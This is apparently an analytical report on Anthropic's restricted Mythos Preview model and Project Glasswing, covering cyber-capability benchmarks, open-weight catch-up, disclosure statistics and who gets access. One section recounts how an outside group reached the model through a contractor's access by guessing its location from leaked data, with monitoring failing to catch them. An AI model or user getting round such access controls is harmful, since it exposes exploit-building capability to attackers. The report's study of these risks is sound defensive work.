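OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with an earlier version of Mythos Preview on one test, but not with the newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April. By May, AISI had also tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing's members received this stronger version, and much of the claim that GPT-5.5 was just as good came from comparing it with the weaker one.

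ExploitBench, which scores models on how far they get in building exploits for known flaws, shows the same gap. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives scores from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview, but its public version restricts high-risk security work, so attackers did not necessarily gain the capability when OpenAI did.

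Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are the greater worry because attackers can run them unobserved and without safeguards. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 won praise on its release in June for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at long tasks. The same week, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

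Government testers rated GLM-5.2 less highly. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still behind the US frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow security tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025.

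AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders. If it lasts four to seven months from April 2026, attackers would get an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against this kind of projection because open-weight models had so far matched only models from before the jump that Mythos made. If open-weight models continue at their old pace, they would also have to make up the seven months by which Epoch found Mythos ahead of the trend, which would move the date to between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because Epoch and AISI use different measures, but it falls within Anthropic's forecast.

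Z.ai's next model suggests that the earlier dates could be more accurate. On 14 August the company warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The warning was also good publicity, as it was with Mythos. But if the headline is right, a downloadable model not far behind the American ones was due at the end of August, less than five months after Glasswing began. Anthropic cannot control when Z.ai releases its model, however long it restricts Mythos.

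Price will not deter attackers much either. A full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open-weight model.

### The unauthorised access of April 2026

A group outside the coalition reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group was a handful of people in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, and that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Using this person's access, they guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds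 that the contractor's employee allegedly used ordinary online research tools.

Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had so far found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It does not seem to have published the outcome.

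According to Bloomberg, the group did not use the model for cyberattacks, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they copied it. That matters because Anthropic can shut out an intruder who is using its service but could never recall a stolen copy. But the group reportedly used the model for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Monitoring is supposed to make restricted access safer than publication, and here it either failed to detect the intruders or failed to stop them.

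David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He may be right about the danger of large groups, but this leak came through Anthropic's own supplier, so a smaller coalition would not have prevented it. Lindner also thought that if a random group on Discord could get in, China must already have done so. He offered no evidence for this, though a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to try, and to keep quiet if it succeeded.

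The premise therefore holds only in part. As far as anyone has reported, restricting access kept Mythos from ordinary criminals. It is unknown whether the restriction also kept the model from the most capable attackers, who can do the most damage with it.

### Shared components and a bank's own code

The members control a lot of important software. When Microsoft fixes Windows or a Linux developer fixes the kernel, hospitals and banks outside the coalition can install the update. Attackers concentrate on such products. Mosk studied 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May). From January 2024 to March 2026, attackers exploited 1.8% of the disclosed flaws in these firms' products within two months, compared with 0.9% of those in other non-Chinese firms' products.

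But other firms disclose far more flaws. Multiplying Mosk's rates by the number of flaws in each group suggests that the 13 firms' products contained only about a sixth of the flaws that attackers exploited quickly. That share understates the coalition's reach, because members may also search open-source code that none of them owns, and because the count gives a flaw in a small website add-on the same weight as one in Windows. Even so, much of the software that attackers exploit comes from outside the 13 companies.

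A bank also has programs that no supplier can repair. Its payment system may be decades old, written by its own staff and connected to bought software in ways that nobody has fully mapped. In *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry*, Abrol describes this mixture and estimates that a bank may need months to identify, approve, test and install a single fix. Abrol runs a company called Galytix and was writing an opinion piece, so this is an informed impression rather than a measurement. If he is right, JPMorganChase can use Mythos to check its own payment system, but that search won't help secure the payment system of a bank in Leeds.

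Utilities have a similar problem with the equipment that controls pumps and turbines. AISI built a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, around such equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview it tested got stuck in the part of the network made up of office computers. AISI reported in May that the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Microsoft's repairs to Windows did not protect a water company that was not in the coalition in April if the weakness was in the company's own control software.

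One reply is that shared components are a sensible place to start, because an attacker usually cannot get a copy of a bank's private program to study, and a flaw in it exposes only that bank. Another is that outside researchers may fill some of the gap. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They seem to have moved to code that Mythos had not yet searched. But few outsiders can search a bank's private code, so this shift helps other software makers more than it helps banks.

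Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of those.

### When a repair prevents harm

Fixing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Security researchers call a second, independent discovery of the same flaw "rediscovery". If nobody would have rediscovered the flaw before the software went out of use, fixing it had no security benefit.

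A simple formula makes this precise:

harm avoided = flaws repaired × chance of attacker discovery × harm per flaw

The number of flaws that members repair is a poor measure of the harm they prevent unless we also know how likely it was that attackers would have found and used the same flaws. In an invented example, members repair 3,000 flaws, attackers would have found and used 10% of them, and each of those would have caused $2 million of harm. The repairs avoid 3,000 × 0.10 × $2 million = $600 million of harm. If attackers would have found and used only 1%, the same repairs avoid $60 million.

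The formula also shows a tension between the first two premises. A flaw that only Mythos can find becomes dangerous only when attackers get a similar model, so there would be little reason to repair it if they never did. The head start is most valuable when attackers are certain to catch up but take long enough for the repairs to reach users first. In June Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, so the fifth premise depends on how fast people can do that work.

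A patch can also increase the danger for people who install it late, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that late installers would suffer $400,000 of the $2 million, and that publishing a patch gives attackers a 10% chance of using the flaw against them. The expected harm after the patch is then $40,000. If attackers had only a 1% chance of finding the flaw without the patch, the expected harm from leaving it alone was 1% of $2 million, or $20,000, so the patch did more harm than good. If they had a 10% chance, the expected harm from leaving it alone was $200,000, and the patch saved $160,000. Repairing obscure flaws is therefore worthwhile only if attackers are likely to be able to find them soon.

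Mosk offers some early evidence on both points. After the launch, Glasswing firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws relative to Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4%. Mosk reads this as a sign that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did.

A more cautious reading is possible, because the number of exploited flaws did not change in his comparison with other large non-Chinese firms. If firms disclose many more flaws and attackers carry on as before, the exploited share falls. It is reassuring that the extra patches did not bring extra attacks, but the steady number is not evidence that attackers lost flaws they were about to use. The comparison also stops in May 2026, too early to show what happens once attackers have better models, which is when most of the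 benefit should come.

### The case for giving everyone access at once

Opponents of restriction can accept that Mythos is powerful and still think that everyone should have it, because a coalition of 200 cannot search the software of hundreds of thousands of organisations, each of which knows its own code better than Anthropic does. The model would also do more good in neglected code. Mythos found almost nothing in curl, which skilled people and other AI tools had already searched, but a hospital's scheduling program that nobody has ever checked probably contains flaws that it would find in an afternoon. Early access went mostly to companies that already had large security teams, so each dollar spent on searching may have improved security less there than it would have elsewhere.

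Restriction also holds back law-abiding defenders more than criminals. A criminal group can use a stolen account or an open-weight model, and can build the kind of system that Vidoc used around a public one, while a hospital that obeys the law has to wait for permission. Fort adds that describing Mythos as indispensable could discourage organisations from using the tools they can already get, and would leave an essential defence under one company's control. He argues that cheap models run on all the code will find more flaws than one brilliant model run only on the parts guessed to contain them. His own false-alarm results weaken this argument, because somebody has to check everything the cheap models report, but the case for searching everywhere would be stronger with a widely available Mythos.

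Finally, earlier warnings of disaster have often been wrong. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released and no cyber catastrophe followed. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits than the Mythos model that coalition members used, and its public version had safeguards. Still, its release shows that a large advance in security skills can reach the public without immediate disaster.

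In the invented example, the disagreement is over how many repairs defenders make in time. Suppose that general release leads defenders to repair 6,000 flaws, twice as many as the coalition, but attackers have the model from the first day and some repairs come too late. If half the repairs are in time, defenders avoid 6,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × $2 million = $600 million of harm, the same as the coalition. If two thirds are in time, general release is better by $200 million, and if one third are, it is worse by $200 million. A coalition whose model leaks to attackers at the start does worst, because it makes only 3,000 repairs and some of those also come too late. If half are in time, they avoid only $300 million of harm.

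| Invented case | Flaws repaired | Chance defenders are first | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, no leak | 3,000 | Certain | $600 million |
| Coalition, leak on the first day | 3,000 | 1 in 2 | $300 million |
| Everyone at once | 6,000 | 1 in 3 | $400 million |
| Everyone at once | 6,000 | 1 in 2 | $600 million |
| Everyone at once | 6,000 | 2 in 3 | $800 million |

With a model like Mythos Preview in April, defenders would probably have lost that race more often than not. An attacker can use an exploit the day the model produces it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write and test a patch, and wait for users to install it. If Abrol is right, that last step alone can take a bank months. Mythos was also furthest ahead at building exploits, the skill attackers need most. Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little, because Anthropic can admit more defenders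 later but can't undo an attack, and no developer can withdraw open weights.

This reasoning supports a short head start much better than a long one. Each month, members fix more of the flaws in their products, and open-weight models get closer to Mythos in capability. The restriction therefore protects less and harms the excluded defenders more. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding Mythos from a hospital or a small bank no longer protects anyone.

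## What was found, what was repaired and who did the work

Early access helps users only if members use it to make repairs, and most published figures count earlier steps in the process. The curl scan mentioned earlier is small enough to follow from start to finish. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, curl's security team spent a few hours on Mythos Preview's five findings and confirmed one. The team planned to release the patch in version 8.21.0 at the end of June.

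The model produced five candidate flaws, people confirmed one, and the maintainers prepared one patch. These figures don't include the number of devices that have installed the patch, which is the number that matters to users. When a total is in the thousands, readers can easily lose track of whether it counts candidates, confirmed flaws, patches or installations.

The word "disclosed" is also confusing because it is used in two ways. Mosk uses it for flaws that have become public. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out on a public mailing list that on Anthropic's dashboard of open-source findings, it means that Anthropic has told the maintainers. Flaws that the dashboard lists as disclosed may therefore still be secret.

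### What the partners say they found

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not say in the update how many of the 10,000 had been confirmed by a person or how many had been repaired.

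Cloudflare reported finding 2,000 bugs in the systems its service depends on, 400 of them serious, and said its staff thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it counts repairs, and many users probably received them soon afterwards, since browsers usually update themselves. The increase is a poor measure of how much better Mythos is than Opus, because Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time.

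Public records show a large rise in published software flaws. Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted the CVE records for high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 major vendors and open-source organisations. These organisations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, while the monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. The counts use publication dates, so the flaws may have been found earlier, and the severity ratings usually come from the organisations themselves. Epoch AI also warns that people may simply be looking harder for flaws. OpenAI started a similar partner programme on 7 May, so Anthropic's model may not account for all of the rise.

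### Comparing firms with and without access

To separate the effect of access from everything else that changed in 2026, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London compared the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese firms from all its models since September 2025, so they served as the group without access. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months before the launch and six months after it.

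His method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the change at the firms without it. If the first group's publications had tripled while the second group's grew by half, the method would attribute a doubling to access. In simplified form, Mosk estimates

log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × access

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The constant α differs by firm and removes lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size. The constant δ differs by month and removes whatever affected all firms alike. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it officially had the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth at firms with access.

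Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784, so the number of flaws members published rose by about 120%. For a firm with the group's average of 29 flaws a month before the launch, that is about 36 more. High-impact flaws, those that can do the most damage, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The rise included both memory errors, which a program's crash can confirm, and flaws such as missing permission checks, which nobody can recognise without understanding what the software is supposed to do.

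A vendor reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw. The median wait from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, so vendors were not publishing a backlog of old reports.

The method works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant difference in their growth before March 2026, when the partners began using the model. He also found no effect when he ran the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier. The result still holds when any one Glasswing firm is removed. That is reassuring because the firms differ greatly, as these monthly averages from Mosk's appendix show.

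| Flaws published per month | Mosk's group | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Glasswing | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Glasswing | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Oracle | Other large firms | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Cloudflare | Other large firms | 1 | 0 | 1 |
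| Tenda | Chinese | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 19 | 16 | 12 |

From June to September, Google and Microsoft accounted for about two thirds of the Glasswing firms' flaws. Mosk's main estimate gives every firm equal weight. When he gave more weight to firms with many flaws, the rise was about 210%.

Cloudflare's row is odd for a company that reported 2,000 bugs. This is probably because Cloudflare runs most of its software on its own machines, so it can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything and has little reason to publish a CVE record. Public counts will miss much of the work at companies like this.

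### How far to trust the comparison

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group because two makers of home routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40% of the Chinese flaws in the study, and most of the 267 firms publish almost nothing. When Mosk kept only the 27 best-known technology companies, the estimated rise fell to about 90%.

Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids anyone who finds a flaw from sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. Those rules date from 2021, so they would distort the comparison only if the authorities had tightened them around the launch. Mosk looked for signs of tightening, but published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, including those that the vendors published themselves. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public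 database.

A bigger problem is that Chinese firms could not use Claude Opus 4.6 either, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onwards, the share due to Mythos fell to about 63%. This may be too low, because the partners were already using Mythos in March and the adjustment attributes that month's effect to Opus. It may also be too high, because it includes the effects of every American model released after the launch, such as GPT-5.5.

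Mosk therefore ran a second comparison with 26 large firms outside China, which could buy the same public models. The rise in this comparison was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. This is partly because he had to stop in May, before Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, and most of the new publications came later.

Some of the 26 firms that Mosk counts as lacking access seem to have had Mythos already. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch, and its May update describes results at Cloudflare and Oracle, which are both among the 26. Coopersmith, who works for Oracle, noted at the time that the update named Oracle as a partner. Oracle's publications had more than doubled by then. Counting members as outsiders makes the effect of membership look smaller than it is. For a typical member, Mythos itself probably added more than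 40% but less than 120%.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to firms like those Anthropic chose, which have a lot of widely used code and a large staff to repair it. Readers could infer little from it about what a hospital or a small software maker could do with the same model.

In the CVE records, published flaws credited to the average Glasswing firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month before the launch to 32 after it. This is the best evidence that access mattered. But flaws credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54 a month, a larger increase in absolute terms, and most independent researchers did not have Mythos. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, and the finder is unknown for about a quarter of the firms' flaws. Still, a good part of the rise probably came from people using public models.

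### Repairs and attacks at the large vendors

Twice as many discoveries could have overwhelmed the engineers who write patches. Mosk tested this with flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme that records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. Glasswing firms took no longer to ship fixes than before, relative to other vendors, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass many of these fixes on to users, still took a median of one day to do so.

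These results are encouraging but incomplete, because the first dataset includes a flaw only after the vendor has fixed it. The slowest repairs from the summer would still have been missing when Mosk collected his data in October. His estimate implies about 470 additional flaws published a month across the 13 firms, whereas the partners claimed to have found over 10,000 serious flaws in their first month. The two figures cover different groups of organisations, and a company like Cloudflare can fix thousands of bugs without publishing any. Even so, Mosk thinks members may have a queue of flaws they have found but not yet repaired.

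The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication fell, mainly because fewer were already under attack on the day they became public. Mosk is more cautious about attacks than his headline result suggests, and attributes this drop to the extra disclosures. Scanning code usually finds flaws that nobody is exploiting, whereas vendors learn of many zero-days because somebody is already using them.

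The 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with the other large firms, but as far as anyone has detected, attackers did not use the additional code in those months.

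Mosk's study covers which flaws firms published and how quickly they repaired them. It has no data on whether users installed the patches, so it cannot show that computers in a typical office became safer.

### Researchers outside the coalition

Large vendors pay outsiders who find flaws in their products, usually through bug bounty programmes. Mosk found that these outsiders moved to other companies' code, based on 7,237 researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

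The 981 researchers who had spent more than half their effort on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws in it. Because most researchers find few flaws, that amounts to only about one fewer per person every two years. Some of the fall may continue a decline that began in 2025. The researchers' earnings are unknown, and someone who is as active as before but works on less lucrative code may still be worse off.

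Newcomers more than replaced them, as the number of flaws in Glasswing products found only by people not credited with any in 2024 quadrupled. Vendors therefore have to deal with more researchers they don't know. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says bug bounty programmes are struggling to keep up with the volume of findings and rewards for outside researchers are falling behind. Some open-source projects had closed their programmes before Glasswing began, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

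### Anthropic's open-source reports

Alongside the partners' work, Anthropic has run its own search of open-source software, for which it publishes a count at each stage. The May figures in this table come from Anthropic's update and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the later figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
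|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| of which without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Known patches as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |

A candidate is any crash or suspicion that one of Anthropic's models produced. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate does not necessarily apply to the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings for review first.

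Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed if it is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because the code is rarely reachable. The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its detection. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 of those as high or critical.

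Anthropic reports flaws by two routes, so not every number in the table is part of the one above it. It had sent 1,862 after independent review and another 3,225 directly to maintainers without review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for everything. The second group may contain false alarms and does not come from the 6,009 confirmed flaws. More than 4,000 of the confirmed flaws had therefore not gone out through the reviewed route. Some were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

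The later stages also overlap. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, but Anthropic counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied. It also counts more identifiers (733) than patches, because a flaw can have two identifiers and can receive one before anybody has fixed it. Only some of the identifiers are public so far. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that three totals were lower in November than in October because it had found many duplicates among its reports and withdrawn some others.

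The share of reported flaws known to be patched doubled between May and November, but the number with no known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those five months or so, Anthropic's totals grew by about 650 reports and 100 patches a month. At that pace, the maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if no more were reported.

In May, Anthropic could fairly say that it was early, since most maintainers still had weeks left before publication was due. That no longer applies to the oldest reports, because all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed 90 days by late August. Even if all 629 patches known in November had fixed flaws from that group, which is very unlikely, 967 flaws would still have had no known patch. Some of the 967 will be duplicates that Anthropic has since removed.

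Other flaws may have been repaired without Anthropic noticing. When a maintainer publishes no advisory, the company has to find the change by scanning the project's code with Claude, and the number it misses is unknown. Maintainers also seem to repair the worst flaws first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14%, compared with 6% of all reports. Judging by the share of all reports patched therefore somewhat overstates the remaining danger.

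None of these figures shows how many users have installed a patch, which was the slow part with Log4j.

### Who does the repairs

Anthropic's models do most of the searching, and its contractors do some of the checking. The maintainers do the rest of the work, which includes working out whether each flaw exists for the 3,225 that Anthropic reported directly.

The surge in reports began before Glasswing. In March, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but that some were now getting hundreds at once. He said each report meant two to eight hours of unplanned work. At that rate, 200 reports would take one person working full time ten weeks to nine months. Many people who sent reports could not answer follow-up questions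 about them, which suggested to Robinson that an AI system had done the work.

A valid vulnerability report can take a maintainer longer to handle than a false one. The maintainer can close a false alarm once it is clear that nothing is wrong, but a real flaw needs a patch, tests, a release and usually a public notice. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says his project now receives many high-quality reports from researchers who use AI well. The Atlantic Council cites him as saying the rate of reports has doubled in a year.

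The maintainers who asked Anthropic in the spring to slow its reports wanted more time to design patches. Anthropic says that a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains open-source cryptography software, thinks the scarce work is now deciding which possible flaws are real, since maintainers and attackers can both run the models to find them. He adds that outsiders can't do much of this work for a maintainer who doesn't already trust them, because a stranger's report needs as much checking as the model's own output. Anthropic's reviewed reports partly address this objection. If 94% of the findings the security firms check are real, a maintainer who knows that can start on the patch sooner.

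Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reported in May that business customers of its Claude Security tool had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's figures don't show how serious the 2,100 were, and Opus 4.7 is a weaker model than Mythos. But the businesses had paid staff who knew the code and could change it without waiting for a volunteer. This suggests that staff time limits repairs more than model quality does.

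### Donations, credits and time

At the launch, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations. Of this, $2.5 million went to OpenSSF and its Alpha-Omega project, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). These donations were small compared with the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic set aside for the coalition.

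The donation looks more generous when compared with only the extra work Anthropic itself has caused. At two to eight hours each, Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take maintainers about 10,000 to 41,000 hours. If the whole $4 million went to those maintainers, they would earn about $100 to $390 an hour. But the money went to foundations with many other duties, and maintainers also receive reports from many other senders. Money also can't quickly free up more hours for a volunteer with a full-time job, although it can pay somebody else to learn the code.

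Anthropic later offered $35 million in usage credits. A maintainer can use them to have a model reproduce a reported flaw, look for similar mistakes, and draft a patch with tests. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, argues that maintainers need free access to such tools because, in the past, only organisations with large budgets could afford the best security technology. He reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, was sceptical at first but now finds some AI-written patches "pretty good". Zemlin is not neutral, since his organisation is a Glasswing partner and received part of the donation, but Kroah-Hartman's change of mind is useful evidence.

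Most maintainers probably don't lack computing power, though. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost nearly $1,300 for each potential flaw. At that price, $35 million would cover about 27,000 flaws, six times the number that Anthropic had reported and that still had no known patch by November. The comparison mixes two companies' prices, but the margin is large. Credits also can't pay wages, and they can be spent only with the company that issued them.

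Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for security and receives 40 real reports, each needing four hours. The work takes 32 weeks. If a model halves the time per report, it takes 16 weeks, still far longer than the 30 days that Anthropic will soon allow for serious flaws. The volunteer also has to learn to use the model, and the model doesn't help someone who has no free hours.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example from curl. Stenberg signed a contract for access to the model, then waited weeks without receiving it. When someone who already had access offered to run the scan for him, he happily accepted, saying he wouldn't have had much time to explore the model himself anyway.

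Anthropic has since started to offer this kind of service more widely. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says another maintainer enrolled curl in a scheme in which Anthropic scans important open-source code on its own machines and tells the maintainers what it finds. Maintainers avoid the cost and trouble of running the search, but they receive findings that no person has reviewed, so a project that was already behind could fall further behind.

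Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega, announced in May, is closer to what maintainers have asked for. It is meant to help them process and sort incoming reports, which is the labor Valsorda considers scarce. Anthropic also commits in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy to suggesting fixes where it can. A suggested fix saves maintainers some of the writing, but they still have to check that it closes the flaw without breaking anything, and they remain responsible for the code long after the credits run out.

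## Which firms and banks are admitted and which are left out

An organisation has to be admitted before it can benefit from a restricted model, and it will still gain little if it has too few staff. One company's use of Mythos takes up some computing time but does not otherwise reduce what is available to others. Places are limited mainly by how many organisations Anthropic can trust and how many staff it has to vet them, because each new member adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of it. The organisations that most need protection are often the ones a convenor would least want to trust with the model.

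### Four ways to choose members

A convenor could rank applicants by how many people an attack on them would affect, or by how widely others reuse their software, since a repair to a shared component helps everyone who installs it. It could also favour poorly defended organisations that attackers can easily reach, or consider how safely each applicant would hold the model and the list of flaws it finds.

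The table applies these criteria to four invented applicants, with invented numbers. The fourth column shows how much access would reduce each applicant's yearly chance of a serious attack, and the reduction is largest for exposed organisations. The last column assumes that misuse of the model would harm 5 million people. Giving the hospital access would protect an expected 300,000 × 10% = 30,000 people, but the 1% risk of misuse would harm an expected 1% × 5 million = 50,000, a net increase of 20,000 people harmed.

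| Applicant | People an attack would affect | Other organisations using its code | Cut in the chance of a serious attack | Chance that it lets someone misuse the model | Net number of people spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 200 million | 100,000 | 0.1 points | 0.1% | 195,000 |
| Volunteer library | 100 million | 50,000 | 1 point | 1% | 950,000 |
| Regional hospital | 300,000 | None | 10 points | 1% | −20,000 |
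| Small bank | 30,000 | None | 5 points | 0.5% | −23,500 |

The cloud company ranks first on people affected, reuse and safety. It ranks last on exposure because it already employs a large security team, and the hospital ranks first. The volunteer library ranks well ahead of the others across the combined columns because 100 million people depend on code that nobody is paid to check.

The hospital's result depends on how many people misuse would harm, which nobody knows. If the number is only 1 million, the hospital's net figure becomes +20,000 and the convenor should admit it, while the small bank still falls just short. The hospital also does better if somebody else runs the model and passes on only the findings, because most of the misuse risk disappears while the benefit of 30,000 remains. This is a good reason to offer weakly defended organisations a scan instead of direct access. Counting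 people also ignores how badly each of them suffers. A hospital that cancels operations may do more harm per person than a cloud company whose customers can't stream films for an evening.

Anthropic estimated in June that an attack on the codebase of most of the new partners would affect more than 100 million people, but this figure was not a threshold for entry. The estimate counts everyone who relies on an organisation's code, so it combines the first two criteria. A volunteer-run software library could reach 100 million people that way, but a regional hospital or a small bank could not. Anthropic's security requirements cover whether an organisation can hold the model safely. The stated test does not include exposure, so the hospital's great need would not have helped it get in. The June group included healthcare organisations, but Anthropic said most of the newcomers provide critical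 infrastructure to many others, which suggests large suppliers more than single hospitals.

Fifth Third, an American regional bank, joined around the same time. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the bank's finance chief attributed the invitation to its role in payments. Fifth Third runs the prepaid cards on which many Americans receive federal benefits, does processing for US Customs, and handles a lot of payroll. The explanation is the bank's guess at Anthropic's reasons. If that guess is right, Anthropic considers the people who depend on a bank's payments as well as those who use its code.

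### Why finance is included

The better argument for including banks is that trouble at one spreads to others, not that their code is widely reused, since few other organisations run it. Suppose Bank A is due to pay Bank B $500 million this afternoon, and B plans to use the money to pay Bank C. If an attack freezes A's systems at noon and B has no spare cash, B pays C late. C is then short of cash too, even though the attack hit only A.

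Banks also share suppliers. Many small banks buy the system that records their customers' balances from a company called a core processor. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 1% yearly chance of a serious outage. If the outages are independent, the chance that five or more banks have one in the same year is about one in 730,000. If the 1% comes from a supplier they all use, the chance that all 20 stop together is one in 100. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) argues that frontier AI is turning cyber risk from a hazard for individual firms into a correlated one for the whole system. It cites Mythos's 83.1% pass rate on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. That score is evidence that attacks will get easier, but the correlation comes from the shared suppliers, which banks had before Mythos.

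The weak point for banks may therefore be their suppliers. SouthState Correspondent, a blog from an American bank, warns that core providers are often attackers' largest way in. In American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*, Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell, a small American bank, also points to core processors and digital banking providers, and says conversations with them have "barely started". JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called banks "rather well-protected" but would not say the same of everything they rely on.

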